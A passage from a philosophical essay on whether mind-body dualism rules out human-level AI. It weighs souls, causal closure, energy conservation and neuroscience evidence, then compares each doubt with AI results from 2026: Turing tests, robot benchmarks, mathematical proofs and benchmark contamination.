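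Cutter concludes that anyone who accepts his two assumptions should have "at least a middling credence" in the hypothesis, meaning a probability above about 0.25, but he thinks it should not be high. That caution seems sensible, because the idea that being fit for a soul is enough to have one is a guess from very few cases. Humans are fit for souls and rocks are not, but humans are also alive, and a soul might require life instead.

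### The differences a critic might cite

Life is the most obvious difference between the aliens and the machines. Since the aliens share none of our chemistry, a critic who calls them alive must define life by general functions such as growing, reproducing, using energy and keeping internal conditions stable. Cutter says future AI systems might do all of these, for example by copying their code with small changes or expanding onto new hardware. He finds it strange that having a soul should depend on whether these systems are alive if that is partly a matter of definition. He also sees no strong reason to think only living things can have souls.

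A critic might say instead that a machine's purposes come from its designers, whereas a living thing has purposes of its own. Cutter answers that a thing can have both kinds of purpose. If scientists made a dog in a laboratory only because they liked floppy ears, the dog's ears would still be for hearing.

Followers of Aristotle may say that an organism is a single unified thing, a "substance", while a machine is only a collection of parts. But if we met an alien, the evidence that it was a unified thing would presumably include intelligent behaviour, parts that work together towards goals, and development in response to its surroundings, and a machine could show the same evidence.

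People make machines, whereas the aliens evolved. To test whether this difference matters, Cutter imagines scientists assembling a human embryo molecule by molecule. If the embryo grew into a normal person, Cutter thinks that person would very plausibly have a soul.

The last difference concerns causal closure. An interactionist may say that souls change what happens in alien bodies, while everything in a computer has a purely physical explanation. Cutter agrees that such a difference would be evidence if anyone had observed it, but nobody has identified an event in a human brain that clearly departs from what physics would predict. People who believe in such events usually do so because they already believe in a non-physical mind. Assuming that the events happen in aliens but not in machines therefore presupposes that aliens have non-physical minds and machines don't. One objection is that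 any outside interference would make a computer crash. Cutter replies that random interference probably would, but souls presumably push brains towards order and good sense, and could do the same to a computer.

### Running identical machines

Cutter proposes an experiment that might provide some evidence about whether computers have souls. Researchers would run the same program on two computers that start in the same physical state, give them identical inputs, and compare their outputs. The outputs should be the same if the computers have no souls, but might sometimes differ if they do, particularly if souls bring a kind of free will that prior causes do not determine.

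Suppose a researcher begins by giving the hypothesis a probability of 0.5. The researcher is certain that the outputs will match if the machines have no souls, and thinks there is a 50% chance that they will differ if the machines do have souls. If the outputs match, Bayes's rule gives

P(souls | same outputs) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3

Matching outputs therefore lower the probability only from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas different outputs would raise it to 1.

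The main limit of the test is that a soul might respond to the same physical state in the same way every time, in which case the outputs would match even though both machines had souls. Repeating the experiment might not help much. If the 50% reflects doubt about whether souls introduce any unpredictability, a thousand matching runs would still leave the probability at about 1/3.

Different outputs would also be weaker evidence in practice than in the calculation. Hardware faults can change a result, and so can small differences in the order in which chips add numbers. If these causes produced different outputs in 5% of experiments without souls, a mismatch would raise the probability to about 0.91 instead of 1. If they produced different outputs in half of those experiments, a mismatch would not change the probability.

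Ordinary digital computers may also be the wrong machines to test, because engineers design them so that random events at the smallest scales do not affect their results. Cutter acknowledges that this might make them unfit for a soul whose free choices are not determined by prior causes. They might still suit a soul that does not need that kind of freedom, and future machines may be less predictable.

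### What a dualist has to add

Dualism rules out human-level AI only if intelligent behaviour requires a non-physical part and no machine could have one. Epiphenomenalists reject the first claim, and property dualists who accept organisational invariance reject the second. Interactionists can accept both, but they need to explain why a soul could join a body made of cells and not one made of silicon.

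Cutter's hypothesis does not show interactionists that human-level AI is possible, because he assumes a machine that already performs at human level. If that performance depends partly on a soul, engineers could not reach that level first and wait for a soul afterwards. But a machine like Turing's child machine might receive a soul early and then learn, just as an embryo, on most dualist views, receives a soul before it can converse.

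Many religious statements about AI do not include the two additions. Robert Long's *Magnifica Humanitas and the AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* (2026) compares Cutter's view with Pope Leo's encyclical. The encyclical denies that AI systems have experiences or understand what they produce, but allows that they may imitate human language, behaviour and analytical skills. It also says that no computational system can create "a conscience that discerns good from evil", but the passages Long quotes do not explain why God could not give a machine a soul. In *Could Robots Become Religious?*, the theologian Marius Dorobantu finds theology more open than naturalistic approaches to the idea of genuinely religious robots.

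The substance dualist Angus Menuge (2025), in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI*, does argue for the additions. He lists five powers that he thinks no purely physical system, including a brain, is likely to have:

- seeing why a statement is true
- realising that one's instructions lead nowhere
- free will
- recognising that some truths could not have been otherwise
- creativity that goes beyond recombining existing things

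Menuge accepts that language models do work that people would need intelligence to do. Several of the powers he describes concern what lies behind the work, and a machine without them might do it equally well. For example, a person soon gives up on an index in which the entries for "infinite loop" and "vicious circle" refer only to each other. A program caught in a loop carries on until something interrupts it, but programmers can add a second program that detects and stops many loops. Menuge objects that the result is a different machine, but that machine still gets out of the loop.

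His claim about creativity does imply a limit on performance. He predicts that an AI system given only what people receive through their senses could not invent a coherent imaginary world of its own. In support, he cites an experiment in which language models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output degenerated into repeating "jackrabbits". The experiment shows only that one way of training fails, which is not enough to conclude that every physical system lacks creativity. One of his examples of human creativity also weakens his case. He says Leonardo da Vinci knew of machines and of flying creatures and conceived of a flying machine, which looks very much like recombining existing things.

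Menuge argues that machines cannot have the powers of a soul because they are collections of parts, not substances. In a system like ChatGPT, he says, many processes run in parallel and nothing stays the same over time, so no single subject does the thinking. But neurons also work in parallel, and synapses keep changing. If a soul can provide a single subject for a brain, Menuge needs a further reason why it could not do so for a machine.

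## Whether anything non-physical acts on the brain

Descartes, Adler and Menuge all think that a non-physical mind helps to produce conversation, judgement or invention, and that a machine without one would fall short. Physicalists answer with a dilemma. If the non-physical mind never changes what the body does, physical causes already produce everything people say and do, and a machine could match people without such a mind. If it does change what the body does, physical causes alone would not have produced some of the events in the brain, and careful observers should in principle be able to find those events.

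### A mind that changes nothing

Epiphenomenalists hold that mental events have no effect on the brain. The usual objection is that pain obviously makes people cry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epiphenomenalism gives their reply, that it is never obvious what causes what. A barometer falls before a storm without causing it, and pain might come before a cry in the same way.

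William James objected that if mental states did nothing, there would be no reason for them to have evolved. Frank Jackson answered that evolution produces many useless by-products, such as the weight of a polar bear's warm coat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the comparison weak because a thick coat has to be heavy, while nothing in the known laws of physics requires a brain state to hurt.

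*In Defence of Interactionism*, a thesis by a dualist, raises another problem for epiphenomenalism. People who say they are in pain seem justified because they feel it. But if epiphenomenalism is true, whether they are justified does not depend on the feeling.

These are reasons to reject epiphenomenalism, but not to doubt that machines can match people. If epiphenomenalists are right, engineers might still fail because the brain is too complex, but not because their machines lack a soul.

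### Elisabeth's question

Dualists who expect machines to fail are usually interactionists, and their oldest problem is how something non-physical could move a body. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia raised it with Descartes in a 1643 letter. She understood that one thing moves another by pushing it, which requires contact and a surface. Descartes held that the soul takes up no space, so she could not see how it could push anything.

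In this simple form the objection is weak. It depends on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "billiard ball" picture, in which things affect each other only by impact. Physics abandoned that picture long ago. The Moon, for example, raises tides without touching the sea. Some philosophers think a cause is just something that its effect regularly follows. If so, a decision could cause a nerve to fire whatever the decision is made of. And some dualists do not share Descartes's view that the soul has no location.

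Even if a soul could move matter, the question remains whether one does.

### The argument from causal closure

The main physicalist argument starts from causal closure:

1. Every physical event that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental events, such as decisions, cause physical events, such as the movement of an arm.
3. The effects of mental events do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes, one mental and one physical.
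4. So mental events are physical.

When a pupil raises an arm, the muscle fibres contract because of electrical and chemical activity in the nerves. That activity results from earlier activity in the motor cortex, which has physical causes of its own. If this chain of physical causes is complete, and the pupil's decision also causes the arm to rise, the decision must be part of the chain.

Closure alone does not imply that everything is physical. It allows for non-physical things that have no physical effects, perhaps including mathematical and moral facts, as the philosopher David Papineau points out in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* (2005). An epiphenomenalist can therefore accept closure and reject the second premise. Interactionists usually reject closure, though a few reject the third premise instead.

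The argument also needs a definition of "physical". Present-day physics is probably incomplete, and nobody knows what a finished physics will include. Papineau's simplest solution is to count anything as physical if it is neither essentially mental nor essentially biological. Closure then means that the causes of a bodily movement can always be traced without including an irreducibly mental one.

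### How the evidence for closure built up

Observation could refute causal closure, and for much of the history of modern physics scientists had no strong reason to believe it. Papineau traces how this changed.

Descartes's physics conserved the "amount of motion", which is mass times speed, regardless of direction. A soul could therefore steer particles without breaking the law. Suppose a one-kilogram ball rolling east at three metres per second turns north without changing speed. Its amount of motion is still 3. Leibniz replaced this law with the conservation of kinetic energy and of momentum, which has a direction. On his account the ball has lost all its eastward momentum, so some other body must have gained it. Leibniz also held that bodies affect each other only by collision, and in his physics earlier physical states determine all later ones. Rather than conclude that the mind is physical,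 he held that mind and body never affect each other and that God had arranged for them to run in harmony.

Newton's physics reopened the question because it allowed forces that act without collisions and set no limit on how many kinds there are. Besides gravity and magnetism, Newton and his followers came to accept vital forces in living bodies and mental forces in conscious ones. By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists had concluded that every force conserves the total of kinetic energy and potential energy (stored energy, such as that of a stretched spring). Mental forces were still possible under this rule, as long as they stored and returned energy according to fixed laws.

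Physiology and molecular biology then did more than physics to change scientists' minds. Researchers learned in great detail how nerves and cells work, and found no sign of anything beyond the basic physical forces. In *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001), Papineau argues that this evidence became overwhelming in the mid-twentieth century, when materialism became the leading view among philosophers. A blog post, *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, notes that the chapter's history is openly speculative in places.

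The argument against a mental force is strong because such a force would be a striking exception. Biologists once expected special forces in every living organ and found none. But most of this research did not look for the effects of a mind, so it could have missed small ones.

### Energy conservation

Many physicalists have thought that physics rules out a soul acting on the brain. If a soul moved matter, it would change the amount of energy in the brain, and the law of conservation of energy seems to forbid that. Cucu and Pitts argue in *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation* (2019) that this objection misunderstands the law.

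In modern physics, conservation applies to every region of space separately. The energy in a region changes only by the amount that flows across its boundary. Cucu and Pitts compare this to the number of people in a room, which changes only when someone walks through a door (assuming that nobody is born or dies there). In symbols,

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·j = 0

where ρ is the energy per unit of volume, j is the flow of energy, and ∇·j is the net rate at which energy flows out of each small volume. A brain takes in energy from food and gives off heat, so its total energy is never constant. It obeys the law as long as each change matches a flow.

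This rules out some popular dualist replies. One is that the soul only moves energy around, adding in one place what it takes from another. But the law would fail at both places if the energy did not cross the space between them. Another reply is that the soul has energy of its own, which it exchanges with the brain. Cucu and Pitts challenge this by asking what rate of change in a belief would balance the energy of a one-gram mass moving at two metres per second.

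The law also has a condition attached. In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved, for the kind of theory that physicists normally use, that energy is conserved if the laws governing a system stay the same over time. The converse also holds, so if something makes those laws vary, energy is not conserved. A weight on a spring is a simple example. Its energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

where m is the mass of the weight, v its speed, x the distance the spring has stretched and k the spring's stiffness. If the stiffness never changes, neither does E. If something outside the system changes the stiffness, then

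dE/dt = ½ (dk/dt) x²

Suppose the spring has a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and is stretched by 0.1 metres, so it stores 0.5 joules. If the stiffness suddenly rises to 102 newtons per metre, the spring stores 0.51 joules. The extra 0.01 joules came from whatever changed the stiffness, so if a soul changed it, the energy had no physical source.

Cucu and Pitts do the corresponding calculation for a field, the kind of thing fundamental physics describes, and get a leftover term of the same form. They use this result against the philosopher E. J. Lowe's 1992 proposal that a mind could influence the brain without creating energy, by very slightly altering a constant of nature there, such as the charge on the electron. The calculation shows that such a change would create or destroy energy.

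A soul that acted on one brain at one moment would make that brain behave differently from matter elsewhere, so energy would not be conserved there. The philosopher Robert Larmer answered in 1986 that conservation applies to a system that nothing outside is affecting, and interactionists deny that the human body is such a system. Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, also argues that conservation depends on the laws staying the same over time. Energy would still be conserved wherever souls do not act. Anyone who insists that it must be conserved in the brain is therefore assuming that no soul acts there, which is the point in dispute.

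Another dualist, Robin Collins, argues that energy is not conserved in general relativity, so a soul acting on a body would not violate conservation of energy. Cucu and Pitts respond that general relativity does have conservation laws, though physicists find them hard to interpret, and that the theory makes it harder for a soul to act on a body.

Larmer's answer succeeds, so the conservation of energy does not refute interactionism by itself. But it commits interactionists to the claim that energy appears or disappears in human brains without a physical cause. Cucu and Pitts accept this and conclude that people should settle the question by studying the brain. They doubt that anyone could usefully measure these changes in energy directly, and suggest asking instead whether neuroscience leaves enough room for a soul to act.

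### Keeping both closure and mental causes

Some dualists accept that physical causes are enough to produce every bodily movement and try to find a place for mental causes as well.

Dualists might say that a movement has two sufficient causes, one physical and one non-physical, just as a man's death might if he were shot and struck by lightning at the same moment. Papineau replies that such coincidences are rare, whereas this one would have to occur every time anyone acted on a decision. Something would have to keep the two causes together, and it is hard to think of a plausible mechanism.

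The philosopher Eugene Mills defends double causes against a different objection, that the mental cause would have nothing left to contribute. A rock's impact is enough to break a window. But if the window is the third broken in the house this year, the earlier breakages explain why it is the third. So a sufficient cause need not explain every feature of its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the reply that being the third this year is a fact about how the breakage compares with others, whereas a decision is supposed to affect the movement itself.

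Lowe made another proposal in 2008, that some brain events produce their effects through a mental event. The brain event and the mental event it causes happen at the same time, so observers see no gap, and the result is always what physics would lead them to expect. Critics object that this looks like an absurd coincidence, and that a theory without the hidden step would be simpler and explain just as much. Lowe's idea fits some versions of the closure principle but not others. Papineau's version requires every physical effect to have an *immediate* physical cause, which excludes Lowe's intermediate step. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* compares several versions of the principle.

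The most recent attempt is the philosopher Bradford Saad's 2025 paper "A dualist theory of experience". According to The Map's *Delegatory Dualism*, a summary on an AI-written philosophy site, Saad thinks that brain states delegate their causal role to experiences that would have the same effects. On this view, when someone in pain winces, the pain causes the wince and the brain state that would otherwise have caused it does not, so the wince has only one cause.

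Any of these views might satisfy a dualist who wants pain to have effects, but none of them gives a reason to doubt that human-level AI can be built. If a movement has two sufficient causes, one physical and one mental, the physical cause would produce it alone. In Lowe's theory, the body does what physics predicts. In Saad's, the experience causes something that the brain state could have caused. A machine with the same pattern of physical causes and no mental ones would therefore behave as a person does.

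### Room in quantum theory

Interactionism is easier to defend under quantum theory, because physical causes then fix only the probabilities of some events. A soul might choose among the possible outcomes without breaking any deterministic law. The neuroscientist John Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck proposed in 1992 that the mind influences the release of chemicals at synapses in this way. Critics say that quantum randomness averages out long before it could affect anything as large as a movement. Defenders say that the brain is sensitive enough for tiny differences to grow, as small disturbances in the air can change the weather.

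Papineau has a reply that does not depend on who is right about this. According to quantum theory, physical causes fix the probabilities of random events. A soul that influenced those events would change their probabilities, so closure would still be false.

Suppose that lifting an arm requires 20 synapses to release their chemicals together, and that according to physics each has an independent 50% chance of doing so. All 20 would then release them together about once in a million attempts (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576). If this happened whenever someone decided to lift an arm, the odds predicted by physics would be wrong for the combination, even if each synapse alone still released its chemicals half the time. An observer who could record all 20 would soon notice. If the soul instead left every probability unchanged, including those of combinations, a machine with an ordinary source of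 randomness would produce the same mixture of behaviour.

Penrose and Hameroff's theory does not help interactionists here, because the quantum process it describes is a physical one.

### Cucu's search for a missing cause

In a later paper, *Turning the Tables*, Cucu (2023) argues that neuroscience already points to a gap in the physical causes of voluntary movements that no outside signal triggers. According to a 2008 review by the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard, the brain activity before such a movement begins in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and passes through frontal areas to the motor cortex, the spinal cord and the muscles. Neurons normally fire faster because other neurons stimulate them. Cucu reasons that this chain of stimulation cannot go back forever, so some neurons must speed up first, and he asks what makes them do so.

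He examines the physical explanations he can think of and finds all of them implausible:

- Hormones generally act too slowly.
- Pacemaker cells, which fire without being stimulated, probably exist only in the heart, and they fire too regularly to explain voluntary action.
- An unusually fast molecule might trigger a neuron by chance, but too rarely. At the junction between nerve and muscle in a frog, each release site spontaneously releases its chemicals only once every 100 to 1,000 seconds.
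- Quantum events probably do not occur at the right times.

Cucu concludes that the energy that changes the shape of the neurons' proteins seems to have no physical source, which is what interactionists would expect. He acknowledges that future research may find one.

Physiology has not established closure in the brain, though some physicalists say it has. Nobody has traced a voluntary movement back through all its physical causes, so closure there is an extrapolation from what biologists have found elsewhere. But the fact that scientists haven't traced all the physical causes is weak evidence that any are missing, particularly when, as Cucu says, nobody has done research aimed at tracing them.

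Cucu's list also contains a mistake. The basal ganglia, where his sequence starts, are full of pacemaker cells. *Cholinergic modulation of striatal microcircuits* describes neurons there that fire 2 to 10 times a second without any input from other cells. The dopamine neurons that die in Parkinson's disease also fire without input, 1 to 4 times a second, according to *Calcium, Bioenergetics, and Parkinson's Disease*. Pacemaker cells also don't have to fire regularly. *Predicting the Responses of Repetitively Firing Neurons to Current Noise* reports that neurons in another part of the basal ganglia keep firing when completely cut off from their inputs, driven by a current of sodium ions. In a living brain they fire at about the same rate but much less regularly, presumably because of signals from other neurons. *Cellular and Synaptic Dysfunctions in Parkinson's Disease* explains that such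 cells carry information by changing the rate and pattern of their firing. None of these papers replies to Cucu, and nobody appears to have published a reply.

The objection about rare events is also doubtful. Kassan's figures imply that a cortical neuron has 33,000 synapses. If each had one release site and worked at the frog's rate, the neuron would receive between 33 and 330 spontaneous releases every second, even though such chance events are rare at any one synapse.

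There may be no first neuron to explain, because a living brain is always active and each burst of activity grows out of earlier activity, back to the brain's development in the womb. Before people move of their own accord, activity in the frontal part of the brain rises slowly for about two seconds. Researchers traditionally took this rise, called the readiness potential, to mark the start of preparation or an unconscious decision. *Probing for intentions* (2025) describes a newer explanation, in which random fluctuations accumulate until they cross a threshold and the person moves. If researchers align many recordings at the crossing and average them, they will see a steady rise, because the fluctuations that reach the threshold are the ones that went up. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* (2017) also proposes that a gradual build-up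 across several regions underlies such movements.

The meaning of the readiness potential is still in dispute. Cucu replies that the fluctuations in brain activity could be an effect of the mind and not the cause of the movement. That is possible, but if ordinary fluctuations are enough to start a movement, the movement is not evidence that something non-physical started it. Haggard, whose review supplied Cucu's sequence, concluded from the same research that neuroscientists should abandon the dualist picture of voluntary action. Even Cutter, who defends the existence of souls, grants that nobody has found a clear exception to physics in the brain.

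### What happens to the mind when the brain changes

Apart from the arguments about causes, a great deal of evidence shows that mental abilities depend on the brain.

An injury can remove one ability and leave others intact. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a man with severe epilepsy. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that Molaison had an above-average IQ of 112 but could no longer form lasting memories of what happened to him. When Milner tested him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, though he was 29.

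Surgeons have also treated epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half processes the opposite side of the visual field, and the left half usually controls speech. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. two pictures at once, a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right. When they asked him to choose related pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half that could speak had apparently not seen the snow, and made up a reason for the other half's choice.

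Cases like this are awkward for Descartes, who thought the mind cannot be divided, but they do not clearly show that the surgery creates two minds. Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two other split-brain patients in 2017. Both could report an object anywhere in their field of view, in speech or with either hand, although they could not compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto's team concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception but not their consciousness.

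Electrical stimulation of the brain can produce experiences. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield touched parts of the brain with an electrode while operating on awake epileptic patients, to find out what those parts did. In 1963 he and Phanor Perot reported that stimulating the temporal lobe had given 40 of 520 patients vivid experiences, such as hearing familiar music or seeing a scene from their past. In a 2009 study, Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients. When they applied current to part of the parietal cortex, patients felt a desire to move a hand or to speak. With a stronger current, the patients believed they had moved or spoken, although their muscles had not moved.

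Anaesthetics can make experience disappear, and researchers can partly track this in the brain. In 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues gave 18 volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine, six for each drug, until they stopped responding. The researchers then sent a magnetic pulse into the brain and measured how complex the electrical response was. With propofol or xenon the response was simple, and the volunteers reported no experiences when they woke. With ketamine it stayed about as complex as in waking life, and the volunteers described vivid dreams. All 18 had been unresponsive, so the measurement reflected whether they were having experiences, not just whether they could react.

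### The brain as the soul's instrument

Dualists reply that the brain is an instrument the soul uses. Damage to the brain might spoil a person's behaviour without harming the soul, just as damage to a violin spoils the music without harming the violinist.

Penfield thought his own results favoured a mind distinct from the brain. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975), he wrote that when he made a patient's hand move by stimulating the cortex, the patient would say that Penfield had done it. He also reported never finding a place in the cortex where stimulation made a patient believe or decide something.

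Penfield's evidence does not support that conclusion. An electrode delivers a crude burst of current to one spot, whereas a decision may require precisely coordinated activity in many regions, so a physicalist would not expect his method to produce one. Desmurget's patients also felt that the desire to move was their own. A defender of Penfield can answer that a sudden urge is not a considered decision, which nobody has yet produced with an electrode.

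The comparison with an instrument works best for speech and movement. It works less well for Molaison's memory loss, since breaking a violin doesn't damage the violinist's memory. Dualists can say that the soul also depends on the brain to store memories, and followers of Aquinas already expect brain injuries to disrupt thought. These replies are consistent with all the findings, but they weaken the doubt about machines. If the brain stores memories, recognises objects, produces speech and generates desires, a machine might do all of these without a soul. The doubter has to identify something that only the soul does and show that people could not perform as they do without it.

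Physicalists also appeal to simplicity. If a soul can do nothing without a working brain, injuries and anaesthetics should have the same effects whether or not people have souls, so these effects cannot decide between physicalism and dualism. Physicalists explain them with one kind of thing, while dualists use two. This is a good reason to prefer physicalism if it explains everything that dualism does. Many dualists deny that it does, because they think no physical account explains why a brain state feels like anything.

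### What closure leaves open about consciousness

None of the evidence resolves that complaint. Sarasso's measurements, for example, show that experience goes together with a certain kind of brain activity. Physicalists expect this because they think experience is physical, and property dualists like Chalmers expect it because they think laws of nature connect experience to brain activity. Causal closure does not decide between these views either. It shows that experiences are probably physical if they affect the body, but someone who is sure that they are not physical can conclude that they have no effects.

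Physicalists have a related problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), most philosophers now reject souls but still have to explain how mental *properties* could affect behaviour. If the electrical and chemical properties of a brain state are enough to make someone wince, it is hard to see what its being painful adds. Papineau answers that the mental cause is not fully separate from the physical one, because the physical facts fix the mental facts.

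This answer matters for machines because it does not tie the mind to neurons. Papineau notes that many physicalists think physically different beings could share a state such as pain. Functionalists among them can allow that a silicon system might feel pain, while a physicalist who agrees with Seth would expect the same system to feel nothing. Both can accept causal closure and the possibility that the system might perform as well as a person.

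## What the AI systems of 2026 show about each doubt

Most of the doubts came with a forecast, and by late 2026 we can compare each forecast with what AI systems have done. Descartes and Adler expected machines to fail at conversation, and Marks and Menuge expected them to fail at creative work. Landgrebe and Smith expect them to fail whenever conditions differ too much from the training data. In 2011 Allen and Greaves judged that AI research was far from its goal and not speeding up.

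### Conversation

Descartes thought that no machine could respond sensibly to everything said to it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports a controlled version of Turing's imitation game. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The 284 participants were undergraduates and people recruited online. A judge guessing at random would choose the machine half the time.

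| Machine | How often judges took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

In 1950 Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. When GPT-4.5 played a character, judges identified it as the machine only 27% of the time.

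The character was a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture, and without it the judges usually spotted the machine. So the test partly measured skill at seeming like a particular kind of person. Descartes asked instead for apt answers on any subject, and a machine that gives itself away by knowing too much may still provide them. Five minutes is also short, and a sceptic could reasonably ask for longer trials with expert questioners. Even so, judges picked the machine over a real person almost three times out of four. That result doesn't fit Descartes's claim that the dullest person could do what no machine could, or Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 prediction that systems trained on recorded conversations would soon fail to meet basic human expectations.

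### Acting in every kind of situation

Machines do much worse on Descartes's other test, sensible action in all the circumstances of life. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put nine language models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks, followed by scored runs in scenes with new layouts and lighting.

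The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It mastered a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt, and all nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without moving the packages. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. The models had particular trouble with gripping. Whenever the robot put a box on a shelf, it did so by squeezing the box between its palms.

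Descartes thought that excelling at one task while being helpless at others was a sign of mere mechanism, and robots still fit that description. In 2026 a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026). Yet robotics engineers still find it hard to make a robot pick up a can of Coke.

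His explanation fits less well. He thought that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, but here one general-purpose model attempted all ten tasks. It seems to struggle mainly with fine control. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a similar pattern on another benchmark, where an earlier Astra model did well at arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number but badly at precise movements. Anthropic's researchers report in *Frontier Red Team* that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move.

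Some failures come from the control software rather than the model. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment with physical robot arms in which Astra stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes.

Human-level AI concerns intellectual tasks, so machines' difficulty with laundry is only weak evidence against it. But nobody can yet claim that a machine has passed Descartes's test of action.

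### Mathematical discovery

Penrose thinks that mathematicians have an insight no computer could have. Marks denies that programs can produce anything genuinely creative, and Menuge argues that human creativity goes beyond recombining existing things. Mathematics is a good place to test these claims because a new proof is either valid or not.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. Mathematicians had believed that this number grows only slightly faster than n. *The Month AI Conquered Math* (Alberto, 2026) recounts that the model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the same distance occurs substantially more often than that. Two months later Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. In The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing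 about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that finding it was exactly what he would expect an AI to manage, because machines can easily check large numbers of polynomials.

Blumberg's point is fair for that case, but later results included proofs of general statements, which no single example could establish. On 6 October OpenAI announced that its agents had solved 372 of about 4,000 long-standing problems it had given them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) puts the average computing used at about three hours of reasoning with one of the company's public models. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that most of the solutions came from a single prompt, and that the solved problems included 90 of the top 500 open problems in one ranking that covers all of mathematics.

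On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

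A defender of Menuge can answer, with some justification, that all this is recombination. Menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* reports that Alpöge describes reaching the Riemann proof by combining ideas. But human mathematicians also combine known methods, and in 167 years they had not found a combination that worked. If recombining old ideas can settle the most famous open problem in mathematics, being able only to recombine no longer limits performance much.

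Marks, by contrast, counts a result as creative if it goes beyond what the programmers can explain. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says no human understands the Riemann proof yet. Alpöge admits that he has not mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. The proof appears to meet Marks's standard, at least until somebody can explain how it was done.

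These results do not test a more demanding kind of novelty, because people had posed the problems that the machines answered. After the first of the Millennium Prize results, 28 Fields Medal winners warned that using open problems to test AI models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or questions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. A system that passed would have found a new way of looking at the world, which is closer to what many people mean by creativity.

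No proof in Lean could refute Lucas or Penrose directly, because Lean is a formal system and their argument concerns truths that lie outside a given system. A very simple program could in principle find any Lean proof by listing every possible string of symbols and checking each one, but in practice it would never finish. With an alphabet of 100 symbols there are 10<sup>100</sup> strings of length 50, and the Riemann proof is vastly longer. To find it, Alpöge and Claude had to judge which few of the possible steps were worth trying. People usually call this insight when a mathematician does it well, and much of the judging here took place on ordinary computers.

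### Whether high scores come from memory

Landgrebe and Smith argue that much of the apparent progress comes from flaws in how it is measured. The internet text that language models learn from may include the questions and answers of tests later used on them, a problem called contamination. Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which leading models scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not reliably solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct answers. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

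A successor, SWE-bench Pro, included private code that models could not have been trained on. Leading models scored about 23% on it at first, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder. They add that developers tune their products to popular tests, and that models used to grade answers rate longer ones more highly.

Much of this is right, and people who work on benchmarks say similar things. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, note that developers sometimes train models to the test and that most benchmarks include only work that is easy to grade. Changing the software that connects a model to its tools can also shift its score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

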